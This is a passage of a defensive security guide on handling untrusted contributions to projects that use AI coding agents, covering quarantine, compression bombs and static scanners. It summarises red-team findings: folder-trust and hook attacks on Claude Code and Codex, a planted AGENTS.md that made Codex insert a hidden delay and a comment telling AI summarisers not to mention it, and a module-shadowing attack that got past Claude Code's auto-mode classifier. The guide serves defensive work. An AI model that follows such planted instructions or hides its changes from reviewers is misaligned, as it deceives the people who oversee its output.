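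Some flaws are in the parser. Larson describes one in which a negative offset sent Python's tar reader back to a position it had already visited, so extraction never ended. The operating system should enforce a time limit, since a program stuck in a loop may never reach its own time check. A disposable machine without secrets limits the damage from flaws nobody has found yet.

A ZIP file can also be disguised as another file type. Programs find a ZIP's directory from the end of the file, so a sender can append a ZIP to an executable, and the result is valid as both. The type check should look at both ends of the file and apply the stricter of the two types' rules.

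A check that covers only the outer layer of an archive misses any archive nested inside it. The extractor should return the inner archive to quarantine as a new item rather than open it automatically, and should record its parent and nesting depth.

### A 10 MB compression bomb

A compression bomb is a small file that expands until it fills the disk or the memory. Most ZIP files use a compression method called DEFLATE, which saves space by replacing repeated data with short instructions to copy what came before. zlib's *Technical Details*, from the developers of the standard DEFLATE library, explains why this has a limit. One instruction produces at most 258 bytes and takes up at least two bits, so a byte can hold at most four of them:

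$$4 \times 258 = 1032 \text{ bytes out for each byte in.}$$

At that limit, a 10 MB file expands to about 10.3 GB. *How Much Can a Webpage Inflate?* reports a measurement close to the limit, in which 10 GB of zeros compressed to 9.7 MB, a ratio of 1,030 to 1. Ordinary data compresses at between 2 and 5 to 1, according to zlib's documentation, so an ordinary 10 MB archive should expand to 20 to 50 MB.

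An extractor cannot rely on the sizes declared in the archive, because the sender wrote them. A bomb with a declared size of 1 MB can expand to 10 GB. The extractor has to decompress in small pieces, keep a running total of their length, and stop before writing any piece that would exceed the limit. *I Came to Drop Bombs* (Marie, 2016) gives a version a few lines long, which caps the decompressor's output at 1,024,000 bytes and reports a possible bomb if any input is left over. With a limit of 100 MB, an extractor would stop after reading about 97 KB of the 10 MB file.

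A nested archive can expand to more than 1,032 times its size, because each layer of nesting adds a further factor of up to 1,032. Checking that the disk has room for 1,032 times the upload's size is therefore not enough. *A better zip bomb* (Fifield, 2019) gives the example of a well-known 42 KB file that expands to 0.6 MB when a program opens only the outer layer, and to 4.5 million GB when it opens all six.

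Fifield also showed how to pass the limit without nesting, by making many entries share one block of compressed data. In his simplified model, a file of $X$ bytes expands to about

$$S \approx \frac{1032}{4 \times 81}\,X^2 \approx 3.2\,X^2,$$

where 81 is the number of bytes each extra entry costs. Doubling the size of the file therefore quadruples the output. For 42,374 bytes the formula gives 5.7 GB, and his actual file produced 5.5 GB. At 10 MB, the standard ZIP format's own limits on the number and size of files hold the output to 281,000 GB. An extractor that counts bytes stops this file at 100 MB too.

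Image files can also expand to many times their size when decoded. Marie compressed a single-colour picture, 10,000 pixels on each side and about 95 MB in memory, to 552 bytes in the JPEG 2000 format. A project that collects malformed images should limit the memory of any program that decodes them, even when the images don't come in an archive.

### Sample limits

The values below would suit a project that mostly receives source code and small test cases. The ratio is PyPI's. The other values are starting points to adjust and don't come from a standard.

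| Limit | Sample value | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded file | 10 MB | A full store |
| Total written, across all layers | 100 MB | Large bombs |
| Any single file | 50 MB | One oversized file |
| Expansion ratio | 50 to 1 | Small bombs that stay under the total |
| Number of files | 2,000 | Millions of tiny or empty files |
| Folder depth | 10 | Folder trees deep enough to break later tools |
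| Archive layers | 2, the second only with a maintainer's consent | Nested bombs |
| Time and memory | 60 seconds and 512 MB, enforced by the operating system | Endless loops and parser flaws |

PyPI chose its ratio to leave room for packages with a lot of data. That ratio alone would let a 10 MB archive expand to 500 MB, so for any upload above 2 MB the 100 MB limit on total size is the stricter one. The counters must also carry over into nested archives. If each inner archive were allowed its own 100 MB, an outer archive containing 2,000 of them could expand to 200 GB without exceeding any limit.

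When an archive exceeds a limit, the job should delete the extraction folder, because Python's tar module may leave some extracted files behind. The original archive stays in quarantine, and the record shows which limit it exceeded. A maintainer can then raise that limit for that archive's hash only.

### Routes that bypass the store

A quarantine can't hold anything that bypasses it, and Taylor and colleagues concede that making everything pass through it is the hardest part of their design.

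Archives most commonly bypass quarantine through the pull request itself, because checking out its branch writes them into the working directory along with the source code. The intake job should list the changed files without a checkout, copy any that must be quarantined into the quarantine store, and leave them out of what the agent receives. GitHub also keeps each pull request's commits in the main repository under a special reference. An agent that has both network access and the ability to run Git commands could fetch the archive from there, so it should not have both.

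Contributors can also attach files to comments or link to files elsewhere. This is dangerous if an agent can fetch web addresses, since a contributor may well ask it in a bug report to download a sample. OWASP advises against letting agents fetch arbitrary addresses without controls on outgoing connections, and an intake agent does not need this ability at all. The intake job can collect attachments from GitHub's own servers, but it should not follow other links, because the owner of an outside server can change the file after review or send different files to different visitors. It should ask the contributor to attach the file instead.

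A Git submodule is a reference to a particular commit in another repository. In a diff, an update appears as one changed line with a new commit identifier, but that line can bring in thousands of files. Git does not fetch submodules by default, and the intake job should leave that default in place. A change to a submodule's address or commit goes on hold until a maintainer has reviewed the other repository's changes as a separate contribution.

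Git Large File Storage (LFS) keeps big files on a separate server and puts a short text pointer in the repository. The pointer looks like source text, so it would pass a check on file types. But if the machine has the LFS extension set up, a checkout replaces the pointer with the real file. The intake job should turn off that download and recognise pointers by their format. A pointer includes the real file's hash and size, so the job can fetch the file into the quarantine store and check that it matches. A configuration file in the repository can change which server LFS uses, so changes to that file also need to be held.

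A dependency list can give a web address in place of a package name, and the installer will then download an archive from that address even though the contribution contains none. Lock files are harder to check because an attacker can keep a familiar package name and change only the download address beside it. The job should compare every address with a short list of approved registries and hold the change if any address doesn't match. OWASP also recommends flagging AI-generated changes to build files if they download anything from outside, which makes just as much sense for changes written by people.

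### How registries and firewalls use quarantine

PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a system first meant to let administrators act on malware reports quickly and reversibly. Until then, their main tool was deleting the project, which was nearly impossible to undo. PyPI had only one full-time security employee, so a malicious package could stay available overnight or through a weekend. Nobody can install a quarantined project and its owner cannot change it, but the owner and security researchers can see its status. Only an administrator can restore or delete it. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers* has since made the main conditions a standard for Python registries: a quarantined project accepts no uploads and offers no downloads.

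Between August and the end of December 2024, PyPI administrators quarantined about 140 projects. They restored one, after its owner fixed a breach of the rule against deliberately unreadable code, and removed the rest. Maintainers of an intake pipeline should expect to release or replace a far larger share, because PyPI quarantines projects that someone has already reported as malicious, while an intake pipeline holds every archive, and most are probably harmless.

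PyPI's quarantine also starts after publication, so people can install a malicious release before it is quarantined. A project that holds files on arrival avoids this gap. PyPI (2025) reports that it handled 66 per cent of the year's malware reports within four hours and 92 per cent within a day, while the slowest took four days. Even a quick response can be too late. PyPI (2026) describes malicious releases of litellm, a library for calling language models, that stole credentials as soon as someone installed them, and removing the releases could not undo those thefts.

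Repository firewalls work more like an intake pipeline. They sit between public registries and a company's own package store, and hold a component before any developer can use it. *Automatic Quarantine Release*, from the firewall vendor Sonatype, recommends holding any JavaScript or Python package that Sonatype's data service has not yet identified. Sonatype's firewall checks each night whether new information has removed the reason for a hold, and if so releases the package automatically. That works for public packages because Sonatype analyses them for all its customers. Nobody else will analyse a stranger's one-off attachment, so an intake pipeline should not release files automatically.

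If the server that decides on policy is down, Sonatype's firewall quarantines new components, according to *Managing the Quarantine*. This is the right default because an outage then causes delay rather than exposure. But in two versions of Sonatype's repository software, a restart reset the quarantine date and released held components, as Sonatype acknowledged when it issued a fix. An intake pipeline can avoid this kind of error by holding every file unless the record contains a valid release for its hash. A file whose record is missing or damaged then stays in quarantine.

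### Three ways out

A file leaves quarantine when it is released, replaced with source code, or deleted. The agent does not decide which of these happens, although it may draft the message to the contributor. The periods below are suggestions.

| Exit | What happens | Who decides | How long the file stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | One file, identified by its hash, becomes available for one stated purpose on an isolated machine | A maintainer who did not send the file | Until the purpose ends, or 7 days |
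| Replacement by source | The contributor sends readable text that does the same job, and it enters the pipeline as a new contribution | A maintainer asks for it and judges whether it is adequate | Until the maintainer accepts the source |
| Deletion | The job erases the file and keeps the record | Any maintainer, or the job itself when time runs out | 14 days without a decision; up to 90 if someone is investigating an attack |

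Releasing a file from quarantine does not put it in the agent's workspace or the main codebase. A maintainer might release a crashing image solely to reproduce the bug on an isolated test machine. Maintainers should also be able to withdraw a release easily. Sonatype's *Release Quarantined Components* warns that a released component cannot be quarantined again, even if it later breaks a policy, unless someone first deletes it from the repository. An expiry date and a status that maintainers can reverse avoid this problem.

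Replacing a quarantined file with its source is the best outcome for anything the project wants to keep. A contributor who sent a compiled library can send its source, and the project can build its own copy. The image project could replace the malformed image with a short script that generates it, which a reviewer can read line by line. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same bytes, a maintainer can also compare the result with the original file. A mismatch doesn't prove bad intent. Larson notes that file order, clocks and tool versions all make archives hard to reproduce.

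The 14-day limit follows Sonatype, which stops checking held components for automatic release after two weeks because by then a developer has probably found an alternative. A bug report can stay relevant for longer, so the job should warn the contributor a few days before it deletes the file. PyPI's administrators wrote templates for this kind of message and used them to tell more than 20 project owners how to correct a violation.

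Deletion removes only the project's stored copy. The file may still be available as an attachment or in the contributor's fork, and GitHub keeps the commits of a closed pull request. The project should therefore keep the record, including the hash, after deleting the file. If the same file arrives again, the maintainer can see the earlier decision and the reason for it.

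## Opening a contribution without running it

Most contributions are source text, which the file policy lets through, so a maintainer or an agent then has to open them. A plain text viewer only displays the files, but programming tools often run parts of a project to display it, check it or work out its structure. Someone who only means to read a pull request can therefore execute its code by accident. For instance, the Rust command `cargo check` looks for errors without producing a finished program, but it still compiles and runs the project's build script.

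The checklist below covers fetching, opening and preparing a contribution. A hook is a command that Git or a harness runs at a set moment, such as after a checkout or at the start of a session. A tool server is a program that gives an agent extra tools, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

| Stage | Item | What starts the program | Does a prompt appear? | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
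| Fetching | Git hooks and settings | Git commands, even `git status`, in a `.git` folder that a stranger supplied | No | Clone the repository and work only in the clone |
| Fetching | Repository hidden in a subfolder | A Git command inside that subfolder | No | Set `safe.bareRepository` to `explicit` |
| Fetching | Filters, which convert files at checkout | Checking out a file that the project assigns to a filter installed on the machine | No | Fetch without a checkout |
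| Fetching | Submodules | A recursive clone or update | No | Leave recursion off |
| Opening | Editor tasks | Opening a folder that has a task set to run at that moment | Folder trust | Stay in the editor's restricted mode |
| Opening | Development containers | Building the container; one setting runs a command on the host first | Folder trust, then an offer to use the container | Decline the offer |
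| Opening | Language servers, which supply type information | Opening a source file; some servers run build scripts or macros | Folder trust, in some editors | Turn off build scripts and macros, or use a text viewer |
| Opening | Harness hooks | Starting or resuming a session | Folder trust; Codex also asks for a review of each hook | Start the harness in an empty folder |
| Opening | Tool-server definitions and environment settings | Starting the harness | Folder trust | Start the harness in an empty folder |
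| Preparing | Package install scripts | `npm install`; `pip download`, if the package needs building | No | `--ignore-scripts` for npm; `--only-binary :all:` for pip |
| Preparing | Build scripts | `make`, `cargo build` or `cargo check` | No | Build only on an isolated machine |
| Preparing | Test discovery | `pytest --collect-only`, which imports the test files in order to list them | No | List tests only on an isolated machine |
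| Preparing | Linters, which check code for errors and style | Loading a plugin or a configuration file from the project | No | Use the main branch's configuration and plugins |

"No" means that the program itself doesn't ask for confirmation. A harness may ask before it runs `npm install`, but the user approves a familiar command without seeing the scripts it will start. Nobody is there to answer on a CI runner, so an intake pipeline has to rely on the last column.

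### Fetching is safer than working in a stranger's folder

Git's documentation describes cloning an untrusted repository and inspecting the copy as generally safe, because cloning doesn't copy the original's settings or hooks. Running Git commands inside a `.git` folder from an untrusted source is not safe. If a contributor attaches a whole repository to a bug report as an archive, a developer who extracts it and types `git status` may run a program specified in the repository's settings. Git's documentation also notes that some developers' command prompts call Git automatically, so the program may run even if the developer types nothing.

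Git maintainer Hamano (2020) quotes a remedy from another Git developer, Jeff King, which is to clone the extracted repository into a new folder and use only the clone. This works because `upload-pack`, the program that serves the data, tries to avoid dangerous settings and hooks in the repository it serves. Git's manual suggests running `upload-pack` under a separate user account for extra safety. An intake pipeline should follow that advice and make the clone on the isolated machine that opened the archive.

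By default, Git does not read the settings of a repository that belongs to another user unless the `safe.directory` setting lists the folder. But files from an archive normally belong to whoever extracted them, so they pass this ownership check.

An ordinary clone can also be dangerous, because an attacker can commit a bare repository as a subfolder of a normal project. A bare repository consists of Git's internal files with no working copy. *Bare Repository Attacks in Git* (Yotam, 2026) explains that when a developer enters the subfolder, Git may discover the bare repository and run its hooks. Since version 2.38, developers can set `safe.bareRepository` to `explicit`, so that Git uses a bare repository only when the user names it. Git ignores this setting in a repository's own configuration, so an attacker can't turn it off there.

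Cloning has also had security flaws. Many of those involving submodules relied on Git running any hooks it found during a clone, according to the explanation of a change to the *clone* command. Attackers could combine this behavior with another bug, such as confusion over capital letters in file paths, to run their own code. An up-to-date Git fixes the known flaws, and cloning without submodules or a checkout reduces exposure to unknown ones.

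### What folder trust permits

When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, many editors and harnesses show a prompt asking whether the developer trusts it. Answering yes also lets the project's configuration start programs, although the question sounds as if it is only about the files.

biuroprasowe.pl's *Alarm dla deweloperów*, a Polish press notice, describes two flaws that the security company Check Point found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One let a project's hooks, tool servers and environment settings run commands without a further click. The other let a project redirect Claude Code's traffic and capture the developer's API key before the developer had confirmed that they trusted it. Anthropic fixed both, and Claude Code now waits for confirmation before it starts outside tools or contacts the API.

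Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined what can happen after the developer says yes. The researchers began with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because it asks for a second decision about hooks. Since version 0.129.0, Codex has computed a hash of each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user reviews it. The hash doesn't cover the scripts that a definition refers to, so a user who approves a hook can't be certain what it will run.

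The researchers then tried a method that didn't use hooks. They added a tool server to the project's Codex configuration, which can specify a program and its arguments. Codex started the program as soon as they opened the trusted project, without anyone having to call the server.

For Claude Code, they used the project's settings file, which can change environment variables, including `PATH`, the list of folders where the operating system looks for programs. They put a folder from the repository at the front of the list and placed a script named `git` in it. Claude Code calls Git at startup to gather information about the project, so it ran their script instead. The script logged the call and passed it on to the real Git, and the session continued normally.

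In both attacks, the code ran before the model received anything and without an approval for a shell command, so a model with better judgement would have made no difference. Attackers already use folder trust in this way. Datadog Security Labs cites fake recruiters who persuaded developers to trust a malicious project, after which the editor ran one of the project's tasks, and three npm packages that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran every time the developer reopened the project.

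Both vendors tell developers to open only repositories they trust, so these results could be called expected behaviour, though Datadog's researchers reply that developers often can't judge which repositories to trust. In an intake pipeline the sender is a stranger, so nobody should ever grant trust to the contribution's folder. The researchers publish a search for suspicious settings, but warn that an empty result doesn't show a project is safe. Any program can attach a meaning to an environment variable, so a list of dangerous names will always have gaps.

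A sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, helps only if it covers these early programs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that many harnesses sandbox only the model's shell commands, while hooks and tool servers often start outside the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole editor and everything it starts.

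Even previewing a file can run code in it. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that the security company Noma found a fault in how Claude Code's desktop application displayed HTML files larger than 256 KB. A script hidden in a fake test-coverage report could run without a new permission prompt and send the developer's keys to an attacker. Anthropic has fixed the fault. An intake tool can avoid this kind of problem by showing HTML only as source text.

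### Preparing a project to be read

A linter can run code supplied with a contribution, but teams often give a reviewing agent linter output on the assumption that linters only read files. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes an attack on CodeRabbit, which sells automatic AI reviews of pull requests and ran RuboCop, a Ruby linter, as part of them. According to BeyondMachines' *CodeRabbit patches remote code execution flaw exposing repositories*, RuboCop processed a configuration file that came with the pull request. Amiet and his colleagues at Kudelski Security used such a file to run code on CodeRabbit's production servers. They obtained its secrets and read and write access to a million repositories.

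CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* confirms the flaw and explains that one tool, RuboCop, was running outside the company's sandbox, against company rules. CodeRabbit fixed this within hours and found no sign that anyone else had gained access. A project that runs a dozen linters on outside code can make the same mistake, so none of those jobs should have access to secrets.

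Preparation can also change what the agent reads afterwards. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's red team, its in-house attackers, wrote a malicious Go library. The team included it in a small program that printed a greeting, then asked Codex to change the wording. The library checked for an environment variable found in Codex's environment and, when it was present, wrote a new AGENTS.md file. Codex followed this file instead of the request, adding a five-minute delay to the program and a comment with an instruction for AI summarisers not to mention the delay.

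NVIDIA attributes the change to the build step, but the library code NVIDIA published writes the file only when the program calls one of the library's functions, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped the attack. The program had to run first, and an agent that tests its own work will eventually run it. Codex's internet access was off, but the attack needed no connection.

OpenAI replied that this added little risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. That's a fair point about the machine, since the library could already run code there and could have edited the source directly. But the reviewer is worse off, because the harmful change arrives in the agent's own pull request, under a description of the harmless task the developer asked for.

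AGENTS.md now reaches more agents. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic announcement of 18 September that Claude Code will read AGENTS.md in any folder without a CLAUDE.md. NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance recommends blocking the agent from changing such files, even with user approval, so that only a person could edit them by hand. The operating system has to enforce this because a harness can check its own file tool but cannot monitor a program after starting it.

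### When the agent's own script runs the attacker's code

An agent with a shell can run a stranger's code even after it has recognised the danger. Johann Rehberger, who publishes as wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, asked Claude Code to summarise a web page that he controlled. Claude Code was in auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to allow each action in place of a person. The attack took six steps:

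1. The server rejected the request from Claude Code's web tool, so the agent switched to `curl`, a command-line download program.
2. The server redirected `curl` to a ZIP archive, which the agent downloaded and extracted.
3. The archive contained encoded records, a program for decoding them and a file called `struct.py`.
4. The agent declined to run the supplied program and wrote its own short decoder in Python.
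5. It ran the decoder from inside the extracted folder.
6. The decoder imported `base64`, a standard Python module that in turn imports one named `struct`. Python searched the working folder first and loaded the attacker's file.

That file behaved like the real module, so the decoding succeeded, but the file also downloaded and started another program. Programmers call this module shadowing, and it is much older than AI agents.

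Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two configurations of a second version succeeded in three of five and four of five. Three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 95 per cent, so the experiment shows that the attack works but gives little indication of how often. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes Rehberger calling the results representative of a motivated attack, "but not comprehensive".

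Anthropic had earlier publicised an outside evaluation in which auto mode let through none of 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. Rehberger's attack was not among them, so his result does not contradict the evaluation. Rehberger says Anthropic replied to his report that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real security boundary is operating-system isolation and control of network traffic.

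A filter for malicious instructions would have found little. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) accepts a reader's argument that the attack was not classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed an instruction from the page. He calls it a "confused environment attack". He also points out that in a few runs the agent noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

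In *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) opened a trusted repository that contained a single picture and gave the agent the routine command `/init`. The agent downloaded and ran untrusted code in six of ten trials, and the classifier allowed it.

AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a modified Python library whose README recommended a security-checking script. The script started a malicious binary, which the researchers had placed next to harmless source code that seemed to match it. Claude Code and Codex both ran the binary. The researchers had asked for "security testing", which arguably invites an agent to run code, so a request only to read the code might have been safer. But the attack used no hooks or configuration files, so a search for dangerous settings would have found nothing.

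An intake pipeline can give the agent no means of running anything, instead of relying on auto mode or human approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure, including in a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers. That may well be true when the reviewers are people who click through prompts all day.

A team that must use a script to process extracted files can start Python with the `-I` option, which keeps the working folder off the module search path. This stops Rehberger's trick in Python but not versions of it in other languages.

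### A service that only returns text

The safest design lets the agent read the contents of contributed files without creating a working copy of them. Git makes this fairly easy because it keeps every version of every file in an object store, a database in which each item's identifier is a hash of its contents. A checkout creates the working copy by copying items from the store into ordinary folders, where hooks, editors and interpreters can find them. A reading service skips the checkout and gives the agent file contents directly from the store.

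1. The service creates an empty repository with its own settings and fetches the pull request's commits into it, without submodules.
2. It records the identifier of the commit under review, so a later push cannot change what the agent reads.
3. It lists the files in that commit with `git ls-tree`, which shows each one's path, type and identifier.
4. When the agent asks for a path, the service looks it up in the list and returns the stored bytes with `git cat-file`. In its plain form this command applies no filters.
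5. It returns a symbolic link as the text of its target, and a submodule as a commit identifier. It follows neither.
6. If a file is too large or isn't valid text, the service returns a short notice and leaves the file to the quarantine process.

The agent needs only four tools: list files, read a file, search, and compare two versions. For comparisons, the service should turn off Git's external diff and text conversion features, since both start other programs. It should also pass paths to Git directly, never through a shell, which could run a command contained in a filename. The harness starts in an empty folder, with its shell and its own file tools switched off.

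The attacks above then fail because the agent only reads the files as text. The harness never loads Datadog's settings file, and no Python process exists to import `struct.py`. The agent may still read instructions meant to steer it, and defending against those requires other controls.

The service still processes a stranger's data, so a flaw in Git could expose it to attack. It should run under its own account, without secrets, on a machine with nothing else valuable on it. It needs network access only while it fetches.

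### What the agent loses

The largest loss is type information. A language server can show a variable's type, where a function is defined and which lines call it. A text search for `close` finds every line that contains the word, but if twelve classes each have a method of that name, it can't show which one a given line calls. The agent has to infer this from the surrounding code, and in a large project it will sometimes be wrong.

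It also has no installed dependencies. If a pull request passes a new option to a library function, the agent can't look up whether the installed version accepts that option, and its knowledge from training may describe an older release. It can't see code that the build generates, and it gets no compiler errors or test results. These limits most affect agents that write repairs, which usually run the tests, read the failures and try again. The limits matter much less for sorting bug reports and reviewing short changes.

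A project can restore some of this without giving the agent a shell. A trusted job can run a language server on the main branch, whose code the maintainers have already reviewed, and save an index of definitions and calls. The index will be accurate except for the lines the contribution changes. The service can also offer the source of the exact dependency versions the project uses, again as text.

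Compiler errors for the contribution have to come from a machine that builds it, such as one running a `pull_request` job without secrets. Error messages often repeat text from the code, so the pipeline should pass on only the file, the line number and the error code. An isolated test run can likewise return only a list of which tests passed and which failed.

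## Static inspection: what it finds and what it misses

Static inspection searches a contribution for signs of harm, using the same text that a reading service displays. Like linters, the scanners need to run on an isolated machine with no secrets and use the main branch's configuration.

### Eight checks, cheapest first

Running the quick checks first can stop some contributions before the slow checks start. The quickest is the type check that quarantine also uses. Most binary formats begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, so a file called `notes.txt` that begins with the letters PK is probably a ZIP archive. Plain text doesn't have a marker like this, so the check can't distinguish a note from a script.

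The next check searches for characters that a reviewer can't see. Unicode, the standard character set, includes some that print nothing and others that reverse the direction of the text, which Arabic and Hebrew sometimes need. If a programmer stores the letters `olleh` after a right-to-left override character, many editors display `hello`, but the compiler reads `olleh`. The check compares every character with a short list and reports any line that contains a match. It needs exceptions for translations and for emoji, some of which contain invisible joining characters.

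A secret scanner looks for the known formats of passwords and keys, and for strings too random to be words. It would flag forty random characters assigned to `api_key` but probably ignore `api_key = "your-key-here"`. In a stranger's contribution, it mostly finds the stranger's own secrets, left in by mistake. It is more useful on the agent's output, where a leaked key may belong to the project.

The fourth check lists changes to the dependency and build files. Suppose a pull request corrects a spelling mistake and also adds `"postinstall": "node make-icons.js"` to an npm project's `package.json`. The script may only draw icons, but npm will run it whenever somebody installs the package. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 72 per cent of 6,420 malicious npm packages abused install scripts. In 21 per cent, the attack was entirely in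 those script entries. A tool that analyses only JavaScript files would miss such an attack, but a simple comparison of `package.json` would show the added line.

Malware signatures are hashes or byte patterns taken from earlier attacks. Antivirus makers test them with the EICAR file, a harmless 68-character text that they have agreed their products will report as malware. Signatures work because attackers often reuse the same code under a new package name. The 6,420 packages contained only 5,699 distinct pieces of malicious code. Signatures miss an attack written for one project because no one has recorded its code before.

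Syntax-tree rules match the structure of code rather than its text. A parser turns the code into a tree of function calls, assignments and other constructs, and each rule describes a pattern to find in that tree. A text search for `eval` matches both the comment "never use eval here" and the call `eval("2 + 2")`, but a tree rule can match the call alone.

Data-flow analysis follows a value through the program, from a sensitive source to a place where it could do harm, known as a sink. Consider these three lines:

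```
host = get_hostname()
message = "Report from " + host
send(message)
```

No single line is suspicious, but the analysis reports that the code sends the computer's name over the network. It can't determine whether the code is stealing data or is a crash reporter that the user switched on.

The last and most expensive check is a language model that reads the code without access to any tools. It can detect when code does something its description doesn't mention. For example, a model may flag a function called `count_words` that also writes a file, whereas a general rule against writing files would flag many legitimate writes.

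### How well the scanners do on malicious packages

Public registries offer far more examples of malicious code for testing scanners than any one project's pull requests could. Guo and colleagues ran 11 detectors on their 6,420 malicious packages and on 7,288 popular harmless ones. They don't list false-alarm rates in the form used below, but these can be calculated from their other figures.

| Tool | Method | Malicious packages found | Harmless packages flagged | Alerts that were correct |
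|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Flags any use of 56 sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% | 50.4% |
| OSSGadget | Text patterns | 91.6% | 79.3% | 50.4% |
| GuardDog | Tree rules and data-flow analysis | 89.9% | 2.5% | 97.0% |
| GENIE | Data-flow analysis with strict conditions | 46.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| SAP, decision tree | Machine learning on 140 code statistics | 65.6% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
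| SocketAI | Language model, three rounds of questions | 44.4% | 0.7% | 98.2% |
| IntelGuard | Language model with examples of known attacks | 93.8% | 1.5% | 98.2% |

The tools differ so much because malicious and harmless packages call the same functions. For example, both build tools and backdoors start shell commands. Packj flags any code that could do harm, so it flags nearly everything. OSSGadget also matches words such as `curl` in README files and comments. GENIE's rules are much narrower. One applies only if at least three kinds of system information reach the same web request, so it misses code that steals only one or two.

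GuardDog performs well because it requires some evidence of purpose, such as a path from sensitive data to the network, and exempts familiar install scripts. However, two of its 22 rules, one for install scripts and one for suspicious web addresses, produce over 90 per cent of its detections. A malicious pull request needs neither an install script nor a suspicious address, so GuardDog may do much worse on pull requests than on packages. Its score may also be slightly too high, because the experts who confirmed which packages were malicious looked mainly at places that GuardDog and OSSGadget had flagged. The false-alarm rates may also be overestimates, because popular packages tend to set off more false alarms than obscure ones.

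Adding more scanners can make the results worse. When Guo and colleagues treated an alert from either GuardDog or Packj as a detection, they caught 665 more malicious packages than with GuardDog alone but flagged 6,015 more harmless ones. GuardDog and IntelGuard worked better together, finding 97.4 per cent of the malicious packages when an alert from either was enough and 86.3 per cent when both had to flag a package.

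Data-flow tools can also report nothing on code with serious flaws. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a solver, a program that proves logical statements, to confirm 90 security flaws in C and Python code written by language models. CodeQL, GitHub's data-flow analyser, flagged none of them with its extended security rules. When the models were asked to review their own flawed code, they recognised 70 of the 89 samples as flawed. The flaws were all accidental and of a kind the solver could prove, so the result doesn't give CodeQL's general detection rate.

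### Disguised code and ageing detectors

Attackers can disguise code by replacing names with meaningless strings, encoding parts of it or scrambling its order. But Guo and colleagues found no disguise or other evasion in 80.3 per cent of the malicious packages. They attribute this to npm not scanning packages before publication. A project that starts to scan contributions should expect attackers to try harder to evade detection.

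Disguise works best against tools that judge the code's appearance. On packages with disguised strings, SAP's decision tree and two other machine-learning detectors each found at most 26.6 per cent, while Packj still found 86 per cent because the calls to sensitive functions remained. IntelGuard's detection rate was at least 66.7 per cent for every evasion technique. Heavy disguise can also make packages easier to detect, as more tools caught packages with four or more techniques than packages with two or three.

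Disguised code can also cause false alarms when a language model works without extra help. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 classified 96.7 per cent of ordinary Python packages correctly but only 68.6 per cent of disguised ones, with 637 false alarms. A test has to include disguised harmless packages to reveal this problem. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026), the paper on IntelGuard, built such a set by running an automatic disguising tool on 1,041 malicious and 1,019 harmless packages. Maintainers can mostly avoid the problem by asking for readable source whatever the contributor's motive, since they can't review disguised code anyway.

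Simple attacks can be harder to detect than elaborate ones. SAP's decision tree found 87 per cent of the malicious packages from 2021 but 39 per cent of those from 2023. Over the same period, the average number of sensitive function calls per package fell from 12.5 to 6.8, and malicious packages came to resemble harmless ones statistically. By 2024–25, about one in eight malicious packages made only one or two such calls, often just to start a single shell command. GuardDog's detection rate recovered because people updated its rules. A project that installs a scanner and never updates it will slowly lose protection without any visible failure.

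### A language model has no single error rate

SocketAI and IntelGuard both used GPT-4.1 mini, yet IntelGuard found more than twice as many malicious packages. SocketAI prompts the model to challenge its own findings, which led it to reject correct detections. It also reads at most 20 files per package, so it missed some malicious code. IntelGuard gives the model similar code from known attacks, with explanations drawn from over 8,000 security reports. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from its published description, so the commercial version may perform better.

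Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, found the opposite weakness. Their 13 models missed few malicious packages but raised many false alarms. In 51 per cent of the configurations they tried, fewer than half of the alerts were correct. They scored each configuration with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of alerts that are correct and $R$ is the share of malicious packages found. The models' average scores ran from 0.40 to 0.99. With one prompting method, a version of Qwen-3 built for coding went from 0 to a perfect 1 when the researchers changed only the temperature, a setting for how much the model's output varies. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the average score across models from 0.74 to 0.23.

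The test used only 10 malicious and 93 harmless files, all short, so one missed attack moves the detection rate by ten percentage points. The exact scores therefore mean little, but the swings are a good reason to test a model with the project's own prompt and settings, and again after changing either. A second experiment asked the models to name what made each of the collection's 370 malicious packages malicious. They missed 59 per cent of the individual signs, so a maintainer who gets an alert should look beyond the lines the model mentions. Ryan and colleagues recommend using models only to choose packages for human review.

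File length also affects detection. Cloudflare, which runs other people's scripts on its servers, tested seven models on 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive. Its *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that the models caught nearly all of those under 500 KB but only 12 to 18 per cent of those over 3 MB. The harmful lines were buried in ordinary library code, and some files were too long for the model to read whole. Because the test included no harmless scripts, it could not measure false alarms. A pipeline should cap the amount of text a model inspects at once, and record a file as unchecked if the model didn't receive all of it.

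### Comments that mislead the reviewer

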